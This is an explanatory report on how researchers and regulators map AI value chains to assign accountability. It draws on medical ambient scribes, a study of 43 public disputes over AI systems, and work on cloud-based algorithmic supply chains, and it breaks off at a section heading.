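# Mapping the AI value chain for accountability: what the maps show and what they miss

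## What an AI value chain is and what accountability along it means

An AI value chain is the network of people and organisations that put resources into an AI system or receive something from it. They put in data, labour, money, computer chips, energy and water. They receive products, income and sometimes decisions about their own lives. Few organisations do all the work alone. Typically one company collects data, another pays people to label it, others train a model and build a product around it, and a hospital, bank or school buys the result.

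Researchers, lawmakers and campaigners draw maps of this network, most often as a row of stages. They do so because someone harmed by a system needs to know who made which decision, who has to answer for it and what could have gone differently. A site is a point in the chain where identifiable people make decisions that others could question or change. A stage map shows the sites in order, while a network map shows the links between the actors.

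### One product, from recordings to the consulting room

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. To build one, a developer, or a supplier it pays, first gathers recorded speech, transcripts and written notes. Annotators, who may work for a separate firm, transcribe the audio, mark who is speaking and correct faulty drafts. Engineers then train a model on this material.

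The company that sells the scribe can rent a general-purpose model, a large model that many other companies adapt or build into products, instead of training one from scratch. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a similar case, in which a firm that makes a tool for finding signs of cancer on lung X-rays buys a voice recognition model from another company so that the tool can transcribe doctors' spoken comments.

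Next the vendor's staff test the scribe, for instance by comparing its drafts with what doctor and patient said, and engineers connect it to the hospital's other software. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells hospitals and other NHS organisations to check whether a product has the certification it needs, to buy scribes that can connect to their electronic patient records, and to accept that safe deployment remains their responsibility. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says clinicians should check that their employer has approved a scribe before they use it, and learn the local rules. The patient has usually had no part in these decisions.

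Data protection law divides the same chain differently. HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) reports that NHS England treats the care organisation as the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A supplier that determines part of the purpose or the means may become a joint controller. A vendor's legal position can therefore depend on what it does with the recordings afterwards. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, describes an American class action alleging that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge, the vendor of its scribe, take recordings offsite and use them to improve Abridge's products. If the allegation is right, patients were suppliers of data to the chain as well as the people at the end of it.

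### Lifecycle, supply chain and value chain

A lifecycle is the sequence of activities a single system goes through, whoever carries them out. A supply chain is the flow of inputs such as data, chips and models from suppliers to users. A value chain includes a wider set of actors and relations. The Brookings brief *A typology of the machine learning value chain* similarly uses "value chain" for how organisations divide up the development and use of a model, as distinct from the technical steps of building one.

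An actor is upstream of another if it is closer to the inputs, and downstream if it is closer to the people affected. The scribe vendor is downstream of the company that trained the model and upstream of the hospital. These positions can shift. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from a US government agency for telecommunications policy, points out that a deployer who fine-tunes a model, training it further on their own data, also becomes a developer.

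*The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2024) makes the fullest attempt to distinguish supply chains from value chains. It starts with the management theorist Michael Porter's 1985 model, in which resources gain value as they move through a firm's activities in a line, and then follows later writers who placed such lines within networks. The paper describes a supply chain as a series of one-way movements from producers to consumers that stops at the end user, whereas resources in a value chain also move upstream and sideways. Both can show data passing from the people it describes to brokers, model developers, application developers and users, but only the value chain also shows money, information and knowledge coming back. It can also include the electricity and water that training consumes and the minerals in the hardware. A map of the scribe's value chain should therefore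 include the hospital's fees and the clinicians' corrections as well as the software.

Attard-Frost and Widder complain that researchers and regulators use "value chain" and "supply chain" interchangeably, and recent work supports them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "AI supply chain" for a set of interdependent actors linked by flows of data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges the distinction in its review of earlier work. The OECD addresses its 2026 due diligence guidance to companies across the "AI value chain", including investors and chip makers, but leaves mining and hardware component manufacturing to separate guidance.

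Their sorting is also a little too neat. They place Brown among the writers who concentrate on data moving downstream, although Brown asks for ways for a downstream organisation to report a fault to the upstream supplier best placed to fix it. The distinction helps mapmakers decide which relations to look for, but the label given to a map is a poor guide to what it contains.

### Accountability and contestation

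People often use "accountable" as little more than a word of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European Union institutions, the political scientist Mark Bovens compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist.

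Suppose an AI scribe records the wrong dose of a drug. The vendor is accountable to the hospital if it must explain how the error arose, the hospital can question and judge that explanation, and the vendor could then face a penalty, such as losing the contract. All three conditions are necessary. A vendor that publishes a description of its training data is being transparent, and the description may help those holding it to account, but publication alone does not oblige it to answer questions. Asking patients for their views before launch does not count as accountability either, because Bovens treats accountability as looking back on conduct.

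The consequences can be informal. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone and still obtain redress, and he counts bad publicity as a possible consequence. This makes the definition realistic but also rather lenient, since a company that answers only to the press meets it when journalists press the company to explain itself, which may not happen for years.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) extend the definition from public bodies to machine learning and draw four questions from it: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The accountable party may be someone who did not cause the harm, such as a company officer who has the money to pay or the knowledge to explain. The forum may include people who speak for those harmed. Brown's X-ray example shows that one product can have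 several forums in Britain. The medicines and devices regulator assesses the tool's safety, the data protection and equality regulators can call for documents about the models inside it, and the care inspectorate looks at the hospital. Each examines the part of the chain within its remit.

Contestation is an explicit demand for explanation, remedy or change, made to an identifiable actor. It can occur without accountability. For example, a patient may write to the company that trained the underlying model, and the company may throw the letter away. The Dayton class action is a contestation that has reached a forum with the power to compel an answer. The patients are suing the hospital, the organisation they dealt with, although the disputed use of the recordings allegedly took place at the vendor.

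### The problem of many hands

Accountability is hard to establish when many people helped to produce an outcome. *Accountability in a computerized society*, by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1996), lists this problem of "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The phrase goes back at least to Dennis Thompson's 1980 article on public officials, which is cited on the web page *The Problem of Many Hands*. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the argument that blame requires both a cause and a fault, and that in a computerised system the visible cause of a mishap is often far from where somebody made the relevant decision.

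Nissenbaum identified four levels at which responsibility is hard to assign, and all four apply to an AI scribe. No single person at the vendor is responsible for every development decision. Different teams write different modules, some of them outside the company. The finished product depends on other systems, such as the patient record, that can fail independently. Hardware can also cause errors, since a bad microphone can produce the same wrong word as a bad model.

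Machine learning adds to this, Cooper and colleagues argue, because developers now reuse whole models as well as code. Many people have worked on a pre-trained model before another company adopts it. Its makers design it for a wide range of uses, so when a buyer's specific use causes harm, it is unclear whether the maker should have stated the model's limits or the buyer should have checked them. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless describe tracing such harms as a technical challenge that engineers can address. Engineers may be able to solve the technical part, but tracing also requires access, which is divided among the actors in the chain. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the US government's standards institute, observes that developers often lack information about how others may use a system, while deployers may not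 recognise that their use carries risks the developer did not foresee. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that no actor in the chain has a complete picture. Other researchers call the limit of what an actor can see its accountability horizon.

Nissenbaum's remaining barriers are the habits of treating errors as inevitable "bugs" and blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of keeping ownership while disclaiming liability. Statistical systems make the excuse about bugs more plausible than it was in 1996. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any missed tumour as one of the errors they predicted, and may keep doing so after the real error rate has risen.

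American doctors are arguing about this division of blame. A brief from the American Medical Association (AMA) gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for clinical AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In November 2026 the AMA asked for legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Where an organisation requires the use of a specific product, the AMA wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors that result. The AMA represents physicians, so it would be shifting liability away from its own members. Still, the rule for compulsory tools is sound in principle, because a doctor who could not refuse the software did not decide to use it.

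### A baseline stage map

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) lays out who does what in a grid of five lifecycle stages and six groups of people, from an organisation's leaders to the communities a system affects. Each cell would hold that group's level of responsibility at that stage. A grid for accountability needs somewhat different columns, because accountability is a relation between those responsible and the forum they answer to.

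| Site | Who decides there | Who could demand an account | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data suppliers, developers, organisations that hold records | People whose data it is, authors and other rights holders, privacy regulators | Sources, consent, removal of particular data |
| Data labelling | Labelling firms, and the developers who write their instructions | Annotators and their unions, client companies, labour courts | Pay and conditions, labelling rules, wrong labels |
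| Model training | Model developers | Companies that build on the model, regulators, courts | Choice of data and training goal, safeguards, a new version |
| Testing | Developers' test teams, outside evaluators | Buyers, product safety regulators | Which people and situations the tests cover, the pass mark, the release date |
| Integration | Product vendors, system integrators | Buyers, regulators | Choice of model, settings, warnings, links to other software |
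| Deployment | Managers and procurement staff at the buying organisation | Staff, patients or customers, inspectors | Whether to buy, where to use the product, training, withdrawal |
| Use | Professionals and other users | The person affected, employers, professional bodies, courts | The individual decision, the record, compensation |

The third column lists candidate forums. Some, such as courts, are forums in Bovens's sense. Others can contest a decision but cannot oblige anyone to reply, and which candidates have that power varies by country. The second column lists people by what they do, whereas statutes attach duties to legal roles, such as "provider" and "deployer" in EU law.

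### Who chooses the stages

The technology doesn't require seven rows, and NIST has changed its own scheme. The draft framework of August 2022, as NTIA summarises it, had seven stages: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building and training the model, verifying and validating it, deployment, operation and monitoring, and use or impact. The OECD's guidance has six phases and puts users in a separate group.

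The baseline table has no row for planning, so it leaves out the people who decided that a system was worth building or what it should predict. Cooper and colleagues count defining the task among the places where harm can originate. The NIST draft has no stage for labelling, and its description of data work covers gathering, validating, cleaning and documenting but does not mention annotators. The OECD includes annotation, but places it among the suppliers of inputs, outside the lifecycle itself.

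Center for Inclusive Change, which commented on NIST's draft, redrew its sequence. The organisation's *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle* accepts NIST's sequence for a system that buyer and developer design together, such as one that determines health insurance benefits. For an off-the-shelf product, such as a background check system, it argues that the sequence may miss critical steps on the buyer's side. Its version adds procurement, a separate deployment stage at the buyer's organisation, the management of adverse incidents and the handling of grievances. These additions matter a good deal for accountability because a hospital can still refuse an AI scribe or set conditions during procurement, and a patient with a complaint would need a grievance procedure.

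The order of the stages is just as open. NIST's 2023 framework arranges the lifecycle in a circle, and its appendix, *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, puts testing in every phase from design to operation. On that view, the "Testing" row in the table is misplaced, or should at least be several rows. NIST is revising the framework again, according to *Audience* (2023), the web version of one chapter.

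Brookings dispenses with stages altogether and sorts chains by the business arrangement between the companies. It finds seven.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can examine or alter the model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | A warehouse operator's own system for allocating tasks | The operator, which built it |
| Contracting | A fraud detection model that a contractor builds for a bank | The contractor at first; the bank may take over maintenance |
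| Restricted access | Image generation that a company sells over the internet | The developer; clients only send inputs and receive outputs |
| Software with machine learning code | Software with which US colleges set tuition | Neither side fully: the vendor never sees the data or the model, and the college usually cannot view the code |
| Online learning | Voice recognition in Amazon's Alexa | The developer; users' data changes the model as they use it |
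| Fine-tuning | A general chatbot that a second company adapts to its website | The second developer, which holds the model itself |
| Integration | Exam proctoring software with separate models for video, audio and typing | The integrator, to the extent that its suppliers share their models |

Two of these arrangements don't follow the usual order of training before deployment. A college buys its tuition software before any model exists, and the model is then trained on the college's own data. Alexa's voice recognition keeps learning while people use it. Someone with a complaint about the college's model who relied on a map that puts training before deployment would go to the wrong company, because the vendor has never seen that model.

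Brookings considers the tuition arrangement even riskier than restricted access, because neither company can make sure that the model works properly. It prefers fine-tuning and integration, where the downstream developer can test what it has. The typology does not fully account for data collection and omits firms that sell evaluation services, and its categories blur when a company lets clients fine-tune a model over the internet. The scribe can fall into more than one category, because its vendor may have fine-tuned a general-purpose model while the hospital may have only restricted access to the result.

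Brookings sees two basic options for governments. They can place the legal duties on the last organisation in the chain and let it pass them to its suppliers by contract, or they can define the actors and give each the duties it seems able to meet. Passing duties on by contract requires bargaining power, and a small clinic has little of it against a large vendor. The AMA has noticed this problem, and its framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle which party bears the cost of a claim, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

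## A 2024 map of where AI can be contested, compared with 43 real disputes

A table of candidate forums does not show which ones people actually use, or how successfully. To map this, *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a one-day workshop at a computing conference in Costa Rica, where up to thirty participants would place examples of contested AI on a chart prepared by the organisers.

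### The planned map

For each site in the value chain, participants would chart who contests AI there, what they contest, and why, when and how. They would then add the challenges, needs and opportunities they had found. The proposal describes the chain in general terms, without a fixed list of sites. The chain runs from extracting materials and building physical infrastructure, through data collection and model development, to human oversight and the effects on people and the environment.

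The Dayton lawsuit over recordings made by an AI scribe would fill one entry. Patients (who) objected to a vendor's alleged use of their consultations (what) to improve its products (why). They filed a class action (how) after the recordings had allegedly left the hospital (when). The "challenges" might include that patients rarely see what a vendor does with a recording.

The organisers also wanted participants to look for blind spots, but blank areas on such a chart are hard to interpret. A blank may mean that nobody objects to what happens at a site, that people object but have no way to contest it, or that no researcher in the room had studied it.

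Balayn and colleagues define contestable AI as systems that stay open to human dispute and intervention throughout their lifecycle. Legal scholars had written about a right to contest automated decisions, and designers had studied how to build ways to object into a product, for example in content moderation. Balayn and colleagues object that this work concentrated on a system's design and outputs. An appeal against a decision is a poor way to question how the developer obtained its data or treated the people who labelled it. Someone who lives beside a data centre may have no output to appeal against, because she may never have used the systems that run there.

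The proposal acknowledges that the wider view faces the problem of many hands. The organisers hoped that looking at the whole chain would also draw attention to challenges brought by communities, since much of the earlier work had focused on individuals.

They reserved the last group session for "transversal" themes, topics that recur across the sites. Their examples were individual and collective contestation, challenges from inside and outside the chain, the goals of contestation and the means that suit them, and differences between places and cultures. These didn't fit on the chart because themes such as geography and collective action aren't stages of production. But listing them separately assumes that a site is much the same everywhere, and the disputes below give good reason to doubt that.

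### What became of the roadmap

The organisers promised an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, with a roadmap for ten years of research, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. Three of them helped to plan a meetup at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. *How Could AI Supply Chain Research Shape HCI Inquiries And Vice-Versa?* (Cha, Widder and colleagues, 2026), which describes the meetup, cites the workshop proposal but no roadmap, and mentions "developing a common research agenda" only as a possible next step.

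The meetup planned three fairly basic discussions, on how participants' work relates to the supply chain, what helps or hinders that work, and what to do next. Cha and colleagues go further in their examples, such as farms that install computer vision in their barns. The farmer depends on the provider and keeps paying a subscription for the cameras, and the farm may have to rebuild its barns around the equipment, which may be worse for the animals. A farmer might therefore have a grievance about the contract or the building even if the software's outputs are faultless.

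The closest thing to a completed map came from a different project, a comparison of real disputes that Yulu Pi published with five other researchers. Pi had co-led the 2024 workshop with Agathe Balayn.

### How the researchers chose 43 disputes

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) asked who contests AI and how, how the challenged organisations respond, and what the outcomes are. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", and got 296 results. They added cases from two earlier academic studies and from the news. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates, of which 43 met their inclusion criteria.

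A dispute counted only if identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation and took concrete action over it. Manifestos, academic critiques and general online discussion did not count. The researchers also distinguished contestation from resistance, in which people evade or trick a system without asking anyone to answer for it. They stopped adding cases once they no longer found new kinds of contester, target, response or outcome.

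One researcher coded every case from news reports, official statements, regulators' findings and court documents. Two others each checked half. The coder and checkers disagreed on twelve cases, mostly because the checker had found evidence the coder had missed, and settled these by discussion.

The criteria required an identifiable target, so the sample leaves out disputes that never started because the chain was too complicated for people to work out whom to blame. This limits what the sample can show about the problem of many hands.

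### Who contested what

Pi and colleagues divide those who contest AI into four types. Affected individuals usually react to a loss of their own, such as a cut in benefits. Public-interest groups support them, or act for a population when the harm is spread thinly. Unions, professional bodies and groups of employees often object before any harm has occurred. Regulators normally hold power over companies, but the researchers count them as challenging "from below" when gaps in the law or foreign jurisdictions limit what they can enforce.

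The paper does not total the participants in its case table, but a count shows that public-interest groups took part in 31 of the 43 disputes, affected individuals in 26, workers' and professional groups in 14 and regulators in 12. Most disputes involved more than one type of participant. The table also shows what people contested, and those categories overlap too.

| What people contested | Cases (own count) | Example |
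|---|---|---|
| Institutional practice | 30 | Idaho's secrecy about how it calculated Medicaid budgets |
| System design | 24 | The Dutch tax authority's use of dual nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims |
| Outputs and decisions | 15 | An Air Canada chatbot's wrong information about fares |
| The setting in which an organisation uses AI | 13 | Facial recognition in the São Paulo metro |
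| Infrastructure and environment | 1 | A planned data centre in Peculiar, Missouri |

These five targets do not match sites exactly, because one organisation's practices can cover several stages. Another count, made for this report, classifies each case once, by the decision its challengers mainly objected to. Thirty-four of the 43 disputes concern the design, deployment or use of a particular system. Six are mainly about taking people's data or work, including the European complaints against Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from scraped photographs. Two concern the development of powerful AI in general, and one concerns the data centre.

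None of the cases is mainly about testing, integrating bought-in parts or labelling, although Kenyan data workers have taken companies to court. Some placements are debatable. For example, users of the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda complained about hate speech as well as its use of personal data from a dating app.

On the same basis, 25 of the 43 cases are from the United States. Canada, France and New Zealand have two each, and ten other countries have one each: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Jordan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The remaining two cross borders, and there is no case from Africa.

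### How organisations responded

Pi and colleagues found six kinds of response, and many organisations used more than one. The totals are again my own count from their table.

| Response | Cases (own count) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defending the system | 20 | Arkansas called its home-care formula "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Withholding information | 16 | Idaho claimed its Medicaid budget formula as a trade secret |
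| Denying or playing down harm | 15 | A US eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity |
| Restricting the right to challenge | 9 | São Paulo claimed an exemption from data protection law for its metro cameras |
| Conceding a little, or late | 6 | Amazon appealed against a French fine and continued the disputed monitoring of its workers |

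Several of these responses move the complaint to another site. After a false facial recognition match led to the arrest of a heavily pregnant woman, Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" by officers. The insurer UnitedHealth said that the people who decided on coverage used its algorithm only for advice. Pi and colleagues accept that such claims can be true. But defendants as well as complainants can use a map of the chain, by pointing to the next organisation along. The researchers advise mapping the suppliers early and, where resources allow, pressing several of them at once.

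### What shaped the outcomes

The paper identifies five factors. People did better when they could trace a tangible harm to a particular decision, when they formed visible coalitions, when the organisation had a cheap alternative, when somebody could enforce a ruling, and when they framed the problem to suit the change they wanted. Pi and colleagues argue that these factors don't substitute for one another. A large coalition, for instance, can't make up for the lack of an enforceable law. They also think tracing the harm matters most early on, and enforcement matters most after a win.

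Their best illustration is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2012 plaintiffs challenged the secret formula Idaho used to set care budgets. When the state claimed the formula was a trade secret, they argued instead that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. A 2017 settlement required a new tool and better appeal rights. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays, and the reform was still incomplete in 2026.

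Other cases fit less well with Pi and colleagues' view that three campaigns failed partly because the harms had not yet happened. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019 largely as a precaution, and Google employees ended the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-footage contract, within months. The residents of Peculiar stopped a data centre before anyone had built it. Challengers could evidently win over anticipated harms where they had a decision-maker they could influence. The paper's other explanation, that the failed campaigns threatened core interests of the organisations concerned, seems stronger.

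The sample can't settle such questions. The researchers derived the five factors from the same cases they use to illustrate them, and they acknowledge that public sources favour prominent disputes. Fourteen of the 43 case summaries cite an earlier study of how organisations came to abandon algorithms, which probably raises the number of abandonments (16 by this report's count). The word "resolved" also overstates some outcomes. Thirteen cases have a duration of zero years, meaning they ended in the year they began, but three of those produced no substantive change. One of them, a campaign against facial recognition in Hyderabad, is still going on according to the paper's summary.

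### Exam grades in the United Kingdom

In 2020 the pandemic prevented British students from sitting their A-levels, the exams on which university places depend. In England, teachers submitted an estimated grade and a ranking for each student. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm that relied heavily on the rankings and on each school's past results. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades and disproportionately affected state schools.

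Students protested with signs reading "Your algorithm does not know me". They objected to being judged by such a method at all, so better statistics would not have satisfied them. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the system "robust" and "dependable". Within days, facing protests and legal threats, the government withdrew the system and restored the teachers' grades. Senior officials resigned and Parliament held an inquiry.

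A stage map puts the students at the far downstream end, while the decisions they objected to were made during design and deployment. This distance hardly mattered, because public authorities controlled all of those stages and already had the teachers' grades to use instead. Every student could also see the harm on a results slip.

Teachers in Houston had a harder time contesting EVAAS, a system that the school district had bought from the software company SAS. It scored teachers on their pupils' progress, and they had difficulty examining it because it was proprietary. Their union sued in 2014, and three years later the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who had no way to challenge them. The two cases differ in many ways, including the number of people affected, but the vendor's secrecy gave the Houston district a defence that the British government lacked.

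### Data centres and land use

At the other end of the chain, residents in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands have protested over the environmental effects and energy consumption of data centres, according to Balayn and colleagues. The baseline table of seven sites has no row for these protests.

Diode Ventures planned a $1.5 billion data centre in Peculiar. Non-disclosure agreements prevented elected representatives from telling residents the details. Residents learned of the plan in early 2024 and organised against it, using campaign materials from a woman who had helped defeat a similar project in Chesterton, Indiana. In October, the town's Board of Aldermen ended the project by removing data centres from its list of permitted land uses.

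Only this one of Pi and colleagues' 43 cases concerns infrastructure, but the Chesterton campaign and the protests in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands suggest that such disputes are more common than that.

Control over land use lets residents stop a data center before it is built, which is more than most people affected by AI can do. But it gives them no say over the models that would have run there, and the developer can look for another town. It also doesn't help people who are later treated unfairly by one of those models.

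### Where governance documents aim

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* classifies laws, standards and other governance documents by six stages of the AI lifecycle, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. The stages come from an OECD framework. The documents mention risks most often at deployment and at operation and monitoring, and less often at data collection and processing. *AI Lifecycle Stages* ranks the stages but gives no figures for them. The Initiative calls the pattern "post-hoc" and recommends more attention to risks at the data stage.

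Disputes and documents therefore both cluster downstream. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both collections lean towards the United States. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance* describes a set of more than 1,000 documents as of March 23, 2026, most of them American. A language model classified the documents. In the pilot, the team chose that model by comparing five candidates with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The initiative's *Risk Subdomain* warns that the model tends to find coverage where a document merely uses the language of governance. *Risk Subdomain* also lists environmental harm among the five least covered risks.

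Counting documents about AI also misses much of the law people have used upstream, which is older and more general. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that the archive behind the count includes only documents that directly and substantively address AI. But Peculiar's residents relied on land-use rules, and authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books relied on copyright. A site can therefore look neglected in the MIT analysis even though people have won there.

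### Whether people can act at a site

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024) proposes three requirements for public contestability: the capability to organise, a separation of powers, and access to alternative and independent information. None of them belongs to a particular stage. In Peculiar, residents could organise, and the elected board could refuse the developer, but residents had little independent information until a campaigner from another state supplied some.

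Google's employees had the first of these in both of their best-known campaigns. More than 4,000 signed the petition against Project Maven in 2018, and Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Hundreds of workers have protested against it, but its terms prevent the companies from stopping the service because of a boycott. Although the employees occupy the same place on the map in both campaigns, the negotiators of the Nimbus contract had already ruled out the concession the workers wanted. This is a cross-site dependency, in which a decision at one site determines what people can achieve at another.

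Country matters at least as much. Police and transport authorities in several places have faced challenges over surveillance software, all at the deployment stage of a stage map. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the legal basis for a police data system in Hesse in 2023, although campaigners say the amended law still falls short. In São Paulo, a judge suspended the metro's facial recognition, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2022 because of a public security exemption. The Hyderabad campaigners demanded a halt to a technology that had no specific legal framework, and obtained nothing of substance. San Francisco's ban came quickly, but in 2024 voters let the police adopt surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year.

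Even a regulator with clear powers may be unable to enforce them abroad. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million for its use of Europeans' data. The company has largely avoided paying, arguing that it has no European presence and falls outside their jurisdiction. In October 2025, the privacy group Noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview's executives.

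## Data flows between companies and how little each can see of the others

The terms of the Nimbus contract limited in advance what Google's employees could win. Dependencies of this kind are common in AI products because companies now rent much of their software from one another. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines how this arrangement affects accountability.

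### Renting a component instead of buying it

When Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands in 1996, a software vendor typically combined its own code with other people's and shipped the buyer a copy. Today a component often stays on its maker's computers. An AI scribe, for example, may send each recording to a model company through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another, and get a transcript back. If the model company changes its model, the scribe works differently too. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem, which used to involve many people within one organisation, now involves many organisations, each of which keeps control of its own part.

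An algorithmic supply chain can be defined by the data that passes between the organisations in it. Even ordinary products can have long chains. A home thermostat may rely on a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers owned by someone else. Universities have bought exam proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition.

The companies in a chain depend on one another unequally. A cloud provider with millions of customers loses little when one of them leaves, while that customer may have no product without the provider. Cobbe and colleagues argue that power in the chain comes from this imbalance, and that owning the technology is only one way to acquire it. Someone looking for the powerful actor should therefore ask whose withdrawal would stop the product, and which company appears at more than one point in the chain. Faults also spread through these dependencies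 and can combine as they do.

### Chains that change each time they run

When a camera system detects a face, it may send the image to a separate recognition service, which has its own suppliers. A match may then trigger a third service that raises an alarm. If no face appears, none of this happens. Because the input determines which companies take part, the full chain may become clear only after the system has produced its result, and a map drawn beforehand can show only the routes the data might take.

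This is less of a problem for mapmakers than it sounds. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that relations between pairs of companies often last, because a developer who has built a product around one provider's service will normally keep using it. A map of contracts should therefore stay accurate longer than a map of data flows. It would still need a date, since developers add features and providers withdraw services.

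### Integration and consolidation

The largest cloud companies sell storage, databases, identity checks and AI to customers in many sectors (horizontal integration). They also own the data centres, networks and interfaces through which these services reach customers (vertical integration). They can refine their models on customers' data, so customers pay for part of the development. Smaller AI companies mostly rent computing from the same few firms. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI used only Microsoft's cloud.

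Cobbe and colleagues saw chains consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* has since set out to measure that concentration. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, writes that interdependence, constant change and integration make it hard to tell which company caused a result. Consolidation, the reviewer adds, creates a political obstacle because some companies may become "too big to fail". A regulator could know which company to blame and still hesitate to act because hospitals and banks depend on it.

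### One company at three points of a chain

Cobbe and colleagues illustrate the argument with a diagram of one application. Its developer sends data to a company that sells an AI service, and that company rents its infrastructure from a large cloud provider (point A). Elsewhere in the chain, a second cloud company uses an AI service from the same large provider (point B). The large provider also hosts the finished application (point C).

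A scribe could easily have a chain like this. Suppose the vendor buys transcription from a specialist firm, buys software from another company to summarise the transcript, and hosts the scribe on a big cloud. The vendor's only contract with the cloud provider is for hosting. The provider's other two roles come through the vendor's suppliers, and the vendor may know nothing about them. If it chose the specialist firm to depend less on the cloud provider, it has gained less independence than it thinks.

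A stage map hides this because it sorts by activity. Point A would probably go under model training or be left out, since the baseline table has no row for infrastructure. Point B would go under integration and point C under deployment. The same company would appear under three descriptions, with nothing to show that one outage, price rise or change of terms could affect all three points at once. A network map with one dot per company would show this immediately, but drawing one requires knowing all the links, and the vendor, the specialist firm and the summarising company each know only some of them.

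### The accountability horizon

A company knows whom it deals with and perhaps whom they deal with in turn, but often cannot find out about anyone further along. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon, and it is usually only a step or two away.

Companies' limited view of one another affects design first. A model developer decides what its model should do, and how to measure success, without knowing the consulting rooms where people will use it. A hospital using the model knows those rooms but has no influence over the design, and often has little information about how the model was trained or tested.

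This limited visibility also affects risk assessment, on which many laws and voluntary frameworks rely. To assess a scribe's risks properly, someone needs to know both how its makers built it and how its users work. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no actor has enough knowledge of both, or enough control over them. They conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for such chains.

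That conclusion probably goes too far, because a hospital can learn a good deal without seeing any training data. It can test the scribe on recordings of its own doctors, with their own accents, and count the mistakes. The test won't reveal the cause of a mistake, and it goes out of date when the supplier updates the model. The hospital is also unlikely to test for a failure that the developer has seen but never mentioned. So assessments made with this limited view will be partial and short-lived, which is a serious weakness, but they still have some value. A company that trains the model and runs the product itself can also see much more.

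*No One to Blame* (2026) takes a bleaker view, listing gaps between organisations among nine conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved. Yet a law can make a deployer answer for a result even if the deployer could not have foreseen it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how the Dutch tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate against the benefit claimants its system flagged for fraud. The country's data protection authority rejected this defence. Companies' limited view of one another makes it hard to discover who caused a harm, but is a much smaller obstacle to naming someone who must answer for it. That person may not have been able to prevent the harm, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that users of AI may be liable for risks they can neither understand nor control.

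### Contracts that keep control and disclaim responsibility

Companies create part of the horizon themselves, through their contracts. Nissenbaum noticed that software vendors kept ownership while disclaiming liability. Cobbe and colleagues point out that providers of online services can go further, because their control continues after the sale. They offer most customers a non-negotiable standard contract, which typically lets the provider change, withdraw or cancel the service at will and disclaims responsibility for what happens through its use. A hospital with its own copy of a program could have kept using the old version.

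These contracts also state each company's role under data protection law. The law puts most duties on the controller and fewer on a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. Providers tend to call themselves processors, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services and would probably count as controllers for that use. The Court of Justice of the European Union looks at the facts rather than the label, but only after somebody sues or a regulator investigates. Joint controllers are supposed to agree on who does what, which is difficult for companies that don't know about each other.

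### What engineers consider their job

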